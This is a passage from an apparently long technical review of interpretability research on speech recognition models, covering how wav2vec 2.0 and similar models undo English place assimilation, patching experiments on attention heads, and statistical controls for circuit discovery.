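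Word-pair frequency also somewhat influences the model, but it cannot explain the results for "mad" and "fun". Neither word occurred before either of its test words in the fine-tuning transcripts, yet the model recovered the consonant in five of the six triggering recordings and none of the six non-triggering ones. "Great match" occurred 40 times, but the model still wrote "greak match" in two of three sentences.

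Another weakness of the word list is that the model could have distinguished most of the contexts by whether the next sound was a stop, without using its place of articulation. Every triggering word begins with a stop ([p], [b], [k] or [g]), while "daughter" is the only non-triggering word that does. "Ma[b] brother" and "ma[b] daughter" avoid this problem because [b] and [d] are both voiced stops. The model recovered "mad" in all three "brother" sentences and none of the "daughter" sentences, as the rule predicts, but this is only one pair.

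Overall, the model compensated more often than the 26 people in the original study. The comparison is loose because the people did a different task. They heard a word such as "clean" alone and then decided whether it occurred in the sentence, which may have made them more sensitive to small differences.

### When both forms are real words

The second experiment used changed forms that are themselves words, as in "a quick ru[m] picks you up", where the speaker could mean "run" or "rum". The non-triggering version was "a quick ru[m] does you good", where only "rum" is possible. Each condition had 38 recordings, based on sentences Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson used with human listeners.

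The model again compensated more often in triggering contexts, but the difference was smaller and both rates were much lower. It usually wrote the word that matched the sound. Many of the non-triggering words here begin with stops, as in "does", "tested" and "took", so the remaining difference is better evidence that place of articulation matters. The drop in compensation suggests that the model corrected many of the earlier forms partly because they weren't words. Different people recorded the two sets, but the results were similar when one man recorded both.

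Pouw and colleagues then tested whether meaning affects compensation. They preceded the target with a sentence that favoured "run" ("It's best to start the day with a burst of activity"), an unrelated sentence, or silence. The compensation rate was the same in all three cases. The average probability of the underlying consonant did not rise either, at 0.14 after the sentence favouring "run" and 0.17 after silence.

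People use the preceding sentence. In the original study, listeners saw a word on a screen immediately after hearing "ru[m]" and had to decide whether it was a real word. After a helpful sentence, they responded about 20 milliseconds faster to the underlying word in triggering contexts, but no faster in non-triggering ones. Pouw and colleagues suggest that wav2vec 2.0 does not use the preceding sentence because predicting individual frames and letters rarely requires it. In a preliminary test, Whisper compensated more often than wav2vec 2.0. The preceding sentence made no difference to Whisper either, even though its decoder predicts text from context.

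### From the surface form to the underlying form

To find where in the network compensation happens, Pouw and colleagues trained probes on a separate collection of recorded sentences. They trained one probe for each layer to distinguish [n] from [m], and others to distinguish the remaining five consonant pairs. They then applied the probes to the frame where the model output the critical consonant.

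When the model transcribed [m] as *m*, the probes favoured /m/ at every layer. When it transcribed [m] as *n*, they favoured /m/ in the early and middle layers and /n/ in the final ones. For an unchanged [n], they favoured /n/ at every layer. The results for the stops were similar.

The agreement between probe and transcript in the last layer is expected, because the model's output layer computes the letter from the same vector. The earlier layers are more informative. If the speaker had pronounced some of the [m]s more like [n], the probes should have detected that from the earliest layers. Instead, the corrected consonants start as [m] and shift toward [n] in later layers, as expected if the model uses context to reinterpret them. The self-supervised version of wav2vec 2.0 showed similar patterns except in its final layers, where the groups converged, so some of the shift may not depend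 on training with transcripts.

Probes have also recovered underlying sounds for another rule, consonant cluster reduction, in which English speakers often drop the last consonant of a cluster, pronouncing "test" as "tes". Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, studied this in recordings of African American English. They trained probes on the [n] of words that had lost a final /t/ or /d/, then tested whether the probes could tell /nt/ from /nd/ in fully pronounced words. Accuracy peaked at 93.5% in a self-supervised wav2vec 2.0 and 95% in Whisper's encoder, both around layer 9.

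Mojarad and Tang conclude that the models represent the shortened forms as variants of the full ones. The probes may instead have recognised the words. The researchers used different speakers for training and testing but do not report using different words, and a probe that recognises a word from training also identifies its missing consonant. Shuffling the labels lowered accuracy to about 50%, but this does not rule out word recognition. Mojarad and Tang did not intervene on either model.

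### Patching "thi[m] packet" into "thi[m] leaflet"

In Pouw and colleagues' main example for patching, the model transcribed "thi[m] packet" as "thin packet" but "thi[m] leaflet" as "thim leaflet". About a third of the 48 sentence pairs show this kind of contrast, and this pair shows it in only one of its three carrier sentences. The example illustrates how the model can compensate, but it doesn't show how the model usually treats "thin".

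The researchers patched one attention head or MLP at a time, copying its output from the run on "thi[m] packet" into the run on "thi[m] leaflet". Each of the 12 layers has 12 heads and one MLP, which gave 156 components to test. They patched each component over six stretches of the recording. In both "thi[m]" and the following word, these were the frame where the model output the critical letter, that frame plus three on either side, and the whole word.

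After each patch, they calculated P(*n*) − P(*m*) at the frame where the model had originally output *m*. A positive difference meant the transcript changed from "thim leaflet" to "thin leaflet".

The effective components and positions suggest a route from one consonant to the other:

1. In layers 1 to 5, patching an MLP's output over the [l] of "leaflet" switched the letter to *n*. Patching a single frame was not enough, and patching the whole word had no greater effect than patching the consonant.
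2. Two attention heads, head 3 in layer 4 and head 2 in layer 5, could each switch the letter when the researchers patched their output in "thi[m]". Patching their output in "leaflet" had no such effect.
3. In layers 6 to 12, patching an MLP worked only in "thi[m]".

Pouw and colleagues conclude that the consonant after the [m] provides the deciding cue, and that this cue has reached the frames of the [m] by the later layers. They attribute the transfer partly to the early MLPs. But an MLP processes each frame separately, so it can only change how the model encodes the [p] or [l], and attention has to carry that information to the [m].

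A further test supports this role for the two heads. The researchers patched only the heads' value vectors, the information they take from each frame, at the consonant after "thi[m]", and this also switched the letter. The attention weights still came from the "leaflet" run, so the heads must give the next consonant substantial weight even when it is [l]. In this pair, then, changing the information the heads carry is enough to change the transcript.

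Choi and colleagues found that a frame encodes its immediate neighbours but almost nothing about sounds two positions away. This pattern was clearest in WavLM and weaker in wav2vec 2.0. It may explain why patching one consonant works as well as patching the whole word.

The switch to "thin leaflet" is an induced over-application, because after the patch the model restores the /n/ even though the [l] could not have caused the change to [m]. Each head is sufficient for this pair, meaning that patching in its activity produces compensation.

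It is less clear what information the heads carry. [p] and [l] differ in voicing and manner as well as place of articulation, and any of these differences could have caused the switch. A patch from "ma[b] brother" into "ma[b] daughter" would be a better test because the following consonants, [b] and [d], differ only in place. The model also wrote "mad brother" and "mab daughter" in two of the three carrier sentences, so the patch would have a difference in output to act on.

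The two [m]s also come from separate recordings, so they may contain different traces of the following sound. Zellou, Kim and Gendrot (2024), in *Comparing human and machine's use of coarticulatory vowel nasalization for linguistic classification*, show that such traces can help identify a missing sound. They cut off the ends of words such as "ben" and "bed" and trained a classifier on wav2vec 2.0's features for what remained. Across all the vowels, the classifier was about as good as human listeners at identifying whether the missing consonant was nasal. This result concerns nasality rather than place, but it is a reason to splice the same "thi[m]" onto both words before patching. The value-vector test is less affected because it changes activity only at the following consonant.

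A control patch from another phrase that doesn't trigger assimilation would also help, because with 156 components and six positions to patch, some patches might switch a close decision just by disturbing it. If patching in activity from "thi[m] ladder" also produced "thin leaflet", the switch would have little to do with assimilation.

When Pouw and colleagues repeated the patching on several other examples, the pattern for the MLPs held, but the heads that mattered varied. The two heads may therefore be specific to certain words or sounds, and the researchers leave open whether a single circuit handles assimilation. They patched components one at a time, so they could not measure how the components interact.

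They also report patching only from the triggering recording into the non-triggering one, and they do not report a lesion or a boost. Their results show that the heads can produce compensation, but not whether the model needs them for it.

### What a lesion and a boost of the two heads should do

If the two heads implement the rule, the reverse patch, from "thi[m] leaflet" into "thi[m] packet", should make the model transcribe "thim packet". Lesioning the heads should also produce "thim packet" but leave the other phrases unchanged. The intact column below shows the model's actual transcripts, and the other columns show the predictions.

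| Recording | Intact model | Both heads lesioned | Both heads boosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thi[m] packet" | thin packet | thim packet | thin packet |
| "thi[m] leaflet" | thim leaflet | thim leaflet | thin leaflet |
| "thi[n] notebook" | thin notebook | thin notebook | thin notebook |

The experimenter should ablate the heads together as well as separately. Patching either one could switch the letter, so each may be able to compensate for the loss of the other.

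"Clean" and "own" are poor tests because the model recovers them whatever consonant follows, and would probably still do so after the lesion. "Lean" and "mad" are better because whether the model recovered them depended on the context. "Re[g] glasses" would test how general the heads' role is. If the heads carry only the information that the next consonant is a lip sound, the lesioned model should still write "red glasses", because the change there comes from [g], which is not a lip sound.

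Boosting the heads by multiplying their output would be risky. Before [l], that output may indicate that the next sound is a tongue-tip sound, and strengthening it could make *m* more likely. A better boost would be to add the heads' average output before lip sounds minus their average output before tongue-tip sounds. This should produce "thin leaflet" and make the model write "run" more often in "a quick ru[m] does you good". If the heads help apply the rule to all three consonants, it should also turn "fa[p] squirrel" into "fat squirrel".

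### Mandarin tones and the role of transcripts

Pouw and colleagues patched a recogniser that had learned from transcripts. Kirby and colleagues used their resynthesised Mandarin tones to test whether a model can learn to compensate without transcripts. They compared a wav2vec 2.0 model trained only on 1,000 hours of Mandarin audio with a version fine-tuned on 178 hours of transcribed speech.

Compared with when they hear an ambiguous syllable alone, human listeners choose the low-falling Tone 3 more often after Tones 1 and 2, which end high, and the high-falling Tone 4 more often after another Tone 4, which ends low. Only the fine-tuned model's vectors showed any compensation, a small shift towards Tone 3 in the later layers, mainly after Tone 1. In the model, Tone 2 had almost the same effect as Tone 4, whereas in people its effect is similar to that of Tone 1.

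The probe results were more mixed. The probes' classifications depended on the preceding tone even for the self-supervised model, and they came closest to human answers at layer 8 of the fine-tuned model. Kirby and colleagues attribute this to the probes' training, in which they learned the tone categories. Another possibility is that the vector comparison missed a real effect, since it measures similarity across all 768 dimensions and a change in a few of them could easily go undetected.

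Part of the probe result may come from differences in the recordings. Context already had a mild effect on the output of the convolutional layers, where each frame covers only 25 milliseconds and most frames cannot include any of the preceding syllable. The test syllables probably differed slightly between contexts because the researchers took them from different natural utterances.

De Heer Kloots and Zuidema, by contrast, found that a purely self-supervised model was sensitive to context for [l] and [r], so it remains unclear whether self-supervised training is enough for a model to learn a phonological rule such as assimilation. Kirby and colleagues plan to follow up with the kind of patching that Pouw and colleagues used.

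### A later intervention with stronger controls

In *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026) intervened on two recognisers that output phonemes (the sounds that distinguish words) instead of spelling. Their experiment concerns which sounds a language has, not a rule triggered by a neighbouring sound. When a speaker switches from French to English mid-sentence, these models often replace English sounds, such as the "r" in "right", with French ones.

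The researchers calculated the average activity for each of 16 languages and found the 15 directions that separate them. They then ran the models on speech in one language and replaced the activity along those directions with the average for another:

h′ = h − proj(h) + proj(c_B)

Here h is the activity at one frame, c_B is the average for the new language, and proj keeps only the part along the language directions.

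After the change, the recognisers lost 86 to 88% of their ability to identify sounds that the original language has and the new one lacks. Their ability to identify shared sounds fell only a quarter to a third as much. A shift of the same size along random directions had almost no effect. Moving the activity towards a third language also removed sounds, but did not introduce the second language's sounds. Replacing the language information with the average for all 16 languages, a form of mean ablation, caused about half as much loss.

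Pouw and colleagues did not include a random change of equal size as a control, which would show whether the two heads' effect depends on the information they carry. They also did not patch from a phrase like "thi[m] carpet", which would show whether that information has to concern a lip sound.

The language directions could also help in studying assimilation. Jiang and colleagues tested English place assimilation alongside French voicing assimilation, in which the final /b/ of *robe* ("dress") becomes [p] before *sale* ("dirty"). If a multilingual recogniser compensates according to the language it detects, shifting an English recording towards French should make the recogniser recover the /n/ of "lea[m] back" less often, and shifting a French recording towards English should do the same for the /b/ of "ro[p] sale".

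## Testing a whole circuit and ruling out false positives

Pouw and colleagues patched components one at a time, so their experiment cannot show whether the heads and MLPs they found form a circuit, a small set of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers remove everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives, then remove only the circuit and check whether the behaviour disappears.

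### Faithful, complete and minimal

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) proposed three criteria for such tests, using a circuit in GPT-2 that picks the right one of two names. Researchers now use them in slightly different versions:

- A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated. This is sufficiency in the sense of running alone.
- A circuit is complete if the rest of the model cannot produce the behaviour without it. The circuit as a whole is then necessary.
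- A circuit is minimal if it has no part it could do without. Each part is then necessary within the circuit.

The GPT-2 circuit came fairly close to the full model. The full model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than for the wrong one, and the circuit's margin differed from that by 0.46, or 13%.

*Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) measures the faithfulness of a whole circuit with the recovery fraction from activation patching. For assimilation, the patched score would be L for "plee[m] pea" after the activity of every component outside the circuit is replaced with its activity from "plee[m] tea". If those components were set to zero instead, the circuit would have to contain everything the recogniser needs to process speech at all. With activity from the paired recording, it only has to contain the parts that respond to the trigger. This makes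 it easier to interpret, but it is sufficient only inside an otherwise working recogniser.

Faithfulness and completeness can give different results when components duplicate or depend on each other. The table reuses the example of the two heads that signal a lip sound.

| Proposed circuit | Either head is enough | Both heads are required |
|---|---|---|
| One head | Faithful, not complete | Complete, not faithful |
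| Both heads | Faithful and complete | Faithful and complete |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the case where either head alone is enough. Head A, head B and the pair all pass a test of faithfulness alone. Preferring smaller circuits makes the problem worse, because it rules out the pair and gives no reason to choose between A and B. A swap settles the question. If head A is given its activity from the "pea" run during the "tea" run, the output changes, which a circuit with only head B would not predict.

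*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a second test of completeness. The experimenter removes the same random parts of the circuit from the full model and from the isolated circuit, then checks whether both change in the same way. If the proposed circuit is head A alone, removing A disables the isolated circuit but not the full model, so the proposed circuit is incomplete.

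The score also depends on which connections the test leaves intact. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the test on text models. One kept only the connections the search had selected. The other kept every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection, which raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

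### A circuit search in HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0

In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) carried out what they believe is the first circuit search in modern speech models. They adapted DiscoGP, a method that *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) introduced for text models. The circuits DiscoGP found in text models kept nearly perfect accuracy with roughly 2 to 3% of the weights and connections.

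DiscoGP gives each weight and each connection a mask, which is 1 to keep it and 0 to remove it. Gradient descent needs quantities that vary smoothly, so the method learns a number *l* for each mask and calculates a score:

s = σ((l + noise) / τ)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and a small τ pushes the result close to 0 or 1. The noise makes the search try both settings. The method then rounds the score to 0 or 1. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

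The search minimises a sum of three terms:

loss = L_fidelity + λ_c · L_complete + λ_s · L_sparse

The first term is small when the circuit gives the target label a high probability. The second is small when the rest of the model spreads its probability evenly over the labels. The third is small when few masks are on. The constants λ_c and λ_s weight the second and third terms.

The researchers added a small classifier to each encoder. They used syllables of one consonant and one vowel from 20 English speakers to test how well the classifier could identify whether the consonant was voiced, which of 24 consonants it was, and which of 15 vowels accompanied it. The table gives accuracy on test recordings.

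| Model | HuBERT: voicing | HuBERT: vowels | HuBERT: consonants | wav2vec 2.0: vowels | wav2vec 2.0: consonants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder with trained classifier | 94.1% | 79.8% | 78.2% | 55.3% | 48.1% |
| Top two layers fine-tuned | 96.9% | 82.5% | 85.5% | 77.8% | 75.7% |
| Circuit | 96.9% | 89.2% | 79.4% | 85.6% | 81.2% |
| Circuit in a random network | 86.5% | 77.3% | 57.4% | 74.3% | 57.6% |

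The voicing circuit in HuBERT kept 1.7% of the weights and 0.8% of the connections. That is still many weights. For comparison, the Transformer layers of the smaller wav2vec 2.0 have about 85 million weights, and 1.7% of those would be 1.4 million.

All five circuits in the table beat the frozen encoder they came from. This is odd, because a circuit that faithfully explains the encoder should also make the same mistakes. In wav2vec 2.0, the consonant circuit was right 33 percentage points more often than the full encoder, so the two must have disagreed on at least 33% of the recordings. On a spoken keyword recognition test, however, HuBERT's circuit scored 91.4%, below the frozen encoder's 97.8%.

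Wei and colleagues offer two explanations. Learning the masks is a kind of training, similar to fine-tuning, and removing weights may also remove noise. The first explanation is very plausible. Their formula allows the target to be either the model's own output or the correct label, and a search that copied a model with 48% accuracy would be unlikely to reach 81%. The search probably learned from the correct labels, in which case it was partly building a better classifier.

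Results from random networks support this reading. In an untrained HuBERT, the search found a circuit that identified vowels with 77.3% accuracy, while guessing among the 15 vowels would give about 7%. In wav2vec 2.0, circuits from random networks did better than the frozen trained encoder on both vowels and consonants. High accuracy from a small circuit is therefore poor evidence that training created the circuit.

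The difference between trained and random networks is better evidence. It ranges from 10 to 24 points in the table, and Wei and colleagues reasonably conclude that pretraining contributes something the search can recover. Their claim that circuits, unlike probes, test whether a model uses its representations goes too far, because neither encoder classifies voicing until someone attaches a classifier and trains the classifier or the masks on the labels. Replacing the trained classifier with a fixed random one barely changed the result (96.8% for voicing in HuBERT), but the masks could still learn the task from the labels.

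The study also does not establish whether the circuit is necessary for the task. The search penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can do the task, but the published results do not report how accurate the rest of the model is without the circuit.

None of these tasks involves a phonological rule. A model can classify [b] as voiced without encoding how sounds change next to each other. A search for the assimilation circuit should start from a recogniser that already writes *n* or *m*, and use that recogniser's own transcripts as targets, including "thim leaflet". A circuit that wrote "thin leaflet" where the recogniser wrote "thim leaflet" would score worse, even though the speaker meant "thin".

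### Circuits for conflicting text and audio

Cho and colleagues looked for two circuits in the same model and studied how they interact. They gave Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, another language model that accepts speech, a written sentence and a contradictory version in audio. For example, the text might say that open stations appear in normal font while the recording says closed stations do. The model then had to choose between "open" and "closed". This task tests how a model handles conflicting information rather than how it applies a phonological rule.

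To find the circuits, the researchers used gradients to estimate the patching effect of every attention head and MLP neuron, which is much faster than patching each one. They ranked the components using 75% of the sentences and evaluated circuits on the other 25%. The smallest circuits with a faithfulness above 0.8 contained 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox.

The overlap between the text and audio circuits is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either, corrected for the overlap between random circuits of the same size. In Qwen2-Audio, the circuits had almost no overlap at the positions that held the sentence (about 0.01). In both models, they overlapped much more at the question (0.54 to 0.68) and at the position that produces the answer (0.66 to 0.89).

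Cho and colleagues also swapped components between the audio and text circuits, because overlap does not show whether two circuits do the same job. Using the audio circuit's components for the question in a text-only task, or the reverse, preserved most of the performance. Swapping the components at the sentence positions reduced performance to nearly the level of random circuits. The same test could show whether a recogniser uses one circuit or three to restore /n/, /t/ and /d/.

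The researchers then replaced each circuit's activity with its average and measured how often the model followed the audio. These are the results for sentences that differed in an adjective:

| Circuit ablated | Qwen2-Audio | Ultravox |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 37% |
| Text | 82% | 92% |
| Audio | 13% | 4% |
| Both | 45% | 39% |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses the audio. The ablation shows that the text circuit matters, but a simpler explanation fits the table equally well. The model may add up the evidence for each answer, in which case removing the text evidence would let the audio determine the answer without any suppression. Measuring the audio circuit's activity with and without the text circuit could distinguish the two explanations. If the text circuit suppresses the audio circuit, that activity should rise when the text circuit is removed.

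### Different circuits can be the same mechanism

When Pouw and colleagues patched other phrases, different heads mattered. Bayat Makou and colleagues show why this does not establish that wav2vec 2.0 handles different words in different ways.

Researchers studied a copying task in five text models from the Pythia family. The model receives a sequence of random words, part of which then repeats, and has to supply the word that came next the first time. They sorted words into four frequency bands and added a mixed condition. For each of the five conditions, they searched for a circuit three times per model, which gave 75 circuits. Each circuit outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size, and removing it reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero.

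Circuits for common and rare words differed, but mostly because of variation in the search. In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared 36.6% of the connections found in either one, while two from the same band shared only 38.5%. In four of the five models, searches on rarer words tended to return larger circuits.

In a more telling test, Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether the differences between conditions mattered. They started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added those found in only one. The added connections helped the other conditions 81 to 97% as much as their own, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly with their own kind of word. A core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest model.

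A negative result is convincing only if the test can detect a difference when one exists. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two tasks, and the same analysis detected the difference. The analysis could still have missed very small effects in the Pythia models, or specialisation at particular positions in the sequence.

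For assimilation, the equivalent test is to find a circuit using "thi[m] packet" and then run it on "lea[m] back" and "ma[b] brother". If the circuit restores the consonant in those phrases too, the differences between the heads found for each phrase may be artifacts of the search.

### Dead salmons and untrained networks

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some gave positive results by chance.

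*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and other causal analyses have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In one of the paper's experiments, probes on every layer of BERT, a text model, predicted whether a film review was positive far more accurately than chance. But at no layer were they significantly more accurate than probes on the same layer of 100 randomly initialised copies.

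The paper responds to the objection that these are faults of particular methods, which better methods will remove. It argues that the proposed improvements, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's complexity, are mostly statistical controls under other names. Even if a network does implement a particular algorithm, whatever mistakes researchers make in finding it, a researcher still needs evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from the alternatives.

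The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis again on *B* control networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of control networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 control networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Wei and colleagues averaged three runs for their syllable tests. Even if each run used a new random network, the p-value could not fall below 1/4, however large the difference in accuracy.

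The HuBERT results show that a random network is a demanding control for a circuit search, but it is an easy one for patching a recogniser, because an untrained recogniser does not transcribe anything and so would have no rule effect to restore. The paper suggests controls that keep more of the model intact, such as resetting the weights of one block or using a partly trained version. The closest control for assimilation would be a recogniser trained on edited speech in which [m] replaces /n/ equally often before every consonant. This model would learn to recover the /n/ but would have no reason to use the next sound, so any "assimilation circuit" that the same analysis found in it would be a false positive.

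### Matching any network to any algorithm

A more theoretical objection concerns causal abstraction, a formal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. A simple algorithm for compensation, for example, sets a variable V to "yes" if the next consonant is a lip sound, and writes *n* for [m] if V is "yes". To claim that a recogniser implements this algorithm, a researcher has to say which part of the network's activity corresponds to V. An alignment map φ specifies this by translating a layer's activity into new coordinates, some of which stand for V.

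The test is a form of activation patching. The researcher copies the coordinates for V from the "pea" run into the "tea" run, converts the result back into ordinary activity, and lets the network finish running. According to the algorithm, the recogniser should now write *n*. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Sutter and colleagues, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The proof has five assumptions:

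1. The possible inputs are countable.
2. Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
3. Some activity in each layer can produce every possible output.
4. The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
5. The network solves the task.

Much of the argument depends on the second assumption. If a layer's activity identifies the exact input, a sufficiently complicated φ can act like a lookup table and turn each swap into activity that gives the desired answer. The match is then no evidence of how the network normally works.

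The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that cannot do the task, which is to choose between two names. The researchers trained flexible maps for Pythia text models of several sizes, and the maps matched the algorithm perfectly even in models with random weights.

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activity but not rearrange it arbitrarily. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But allowing only linear maps means assuming that networks represent causal variables linearly. The same paper cites small recurrent networks that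 store sequences non-linearly, and the word-repetition network described earlier seems to adjust its representation of a sound to the sound's position. A linear map could miss a real rule in such a network.

A second reply is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed. This reply is more useful than the first for research on sound rules, because a rule has to apply to new words anyway.

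The objection has little force against the patches of Pouw and colleagues, who copied a head's output unchanged and trained no map that could overfit. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under every corresponding intervention without this showing where the network represents each variable, so even these patches may not locate a variable.

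### What a prediction made in advance can rule out

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Morcos and a co-author, 2020) argues that researchers should turn their intuitions about networks into clear hypotheses that could fail. Phonological predictions of the kind Salhan and Voudouris propose meet this standard well and protect against reading a rule into whatever errors happen to appear.

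Predicting the output in advance does not rule out false positives from a long search. A researcher who predicts "thin leaflet" and then tries hundreds of patches may find one that produces it by chance. To guard against this, the researcher has to either name the component in advance too, or choose it using one set of words and test it on another.

A fixed prediction does not answer the mapping objection either. Sutter and colleagues also chose their algorithms in advance, then trained the map φ to produce the outputs those algorithms predicted. More precise predictions would only have given the map a more precise target. A prediction is a real test when it concerns something the map was not trained on. For example, a map trained on swaps between "plee[m] pea" and "plee[m] tea" could be frozen and used to predict the effect of a lesion on other invented words. If the map had only memorised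 the training recordings, it should fail.

Two statements of a rule can also predict the same outputs in every condition tested. The experimenter then needs a new context in which their predictions differ, because advance planning alone cannot distinguish them.

### New words and speakers

A component chosen because it works on certain recordings will look better on those recordings than on others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with a circuit in GPT-2. The circuit was found on sentences about two people, and its faithfulness was 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three. Because it barely worked even on the kind of sentence it was found on, its failure on the other kind is weak evidence about how well circuits generalize.

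The search and test sets must contain different words and speakers, not just different recordings. If one speaker's "plee[m] pea" is in the search set and another's is in the test set, a component can pass the test by storing the word "pleen". Wei and colleagues do not say whether their test syllables came from new speakers, so some of their circuits' accuracy may depend on familiar voices.

The search could use ten of the 20 invented words suggested earlier, recorded by two of the four speakers, and the final test could use the other ten words, recorded by the other two speakers. Each set would have 120 recordings. The remaining 240 combine new words with familiar speakers or familiar words with new speakers, so if the final test fails, they can help show whether the new words or the new speakers were responsible.

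### Correcting for many tests

Pouw and colleagues had 936 patches to test for one pair of phrases, one for each of 156 components in each of six stretches of the recording. If the patches had no effect and each had a 5% chance of passing a significance test, about 47 would pass.

The strictest common correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it would require p to be below 0.05/936, or about 0.00005. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the less severe Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

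p_k ≤ (k / m) · q

where *k* is its position in the list, *m* is the number of tests and *q* is the proportion of false positives one is willing to accept among the results. All the results up to that position count as significant. With 936 tests and *q* at 0.05, the tenth smallest p-value would have to be at most 0.0005.

Small sets of words can make these thresholds impossible to reach. Suppose a patch raises L in all ten test words. If increases and decreases were equally likely, the chance of ten increases would be 1 in 1,024, or about 0.001. That would fail the Bonferroni correction for 936 tests, even though no result could be more consistent. The same result would be strong evidence for a single head chosen beforehand on other words. It is therefore often better to use some of the words to choose what to test and the rest to test it than to test everything on all of them.

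### What counts as one observation

A claim about a phonological rule is a claim about words in general, so the number of words limits the strength of the evidence. Recordings of the same word tend to give similar results, and frames from the same recording even more so. A common approximation for the effective number of observations is

n_effective = n / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of measurements, *r* is the number per word and ρ is the correlation between measurements of the same word. Twenty words from four speakers give 80 values of D. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 32 independent values, and if ρ is 1, only 20. Treating every frame as a separate observation could make a trivial difference look highly significant. The simplest solution is to average D over the speakers for each word and compare the words, then average over the words for each speaker to check that the effect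 does not come from one voice.

Testing one trained copy of wav2vec 2.0 on thousands of recordings can establish that this copy relies on a certain head. A claim that this type of model learns assimilation in a certain way requires testing several copies trained from different random starting points. The important head will probably have a different number in each copy, so researchers should compare which frames the heads attend to and how much D falls without them.
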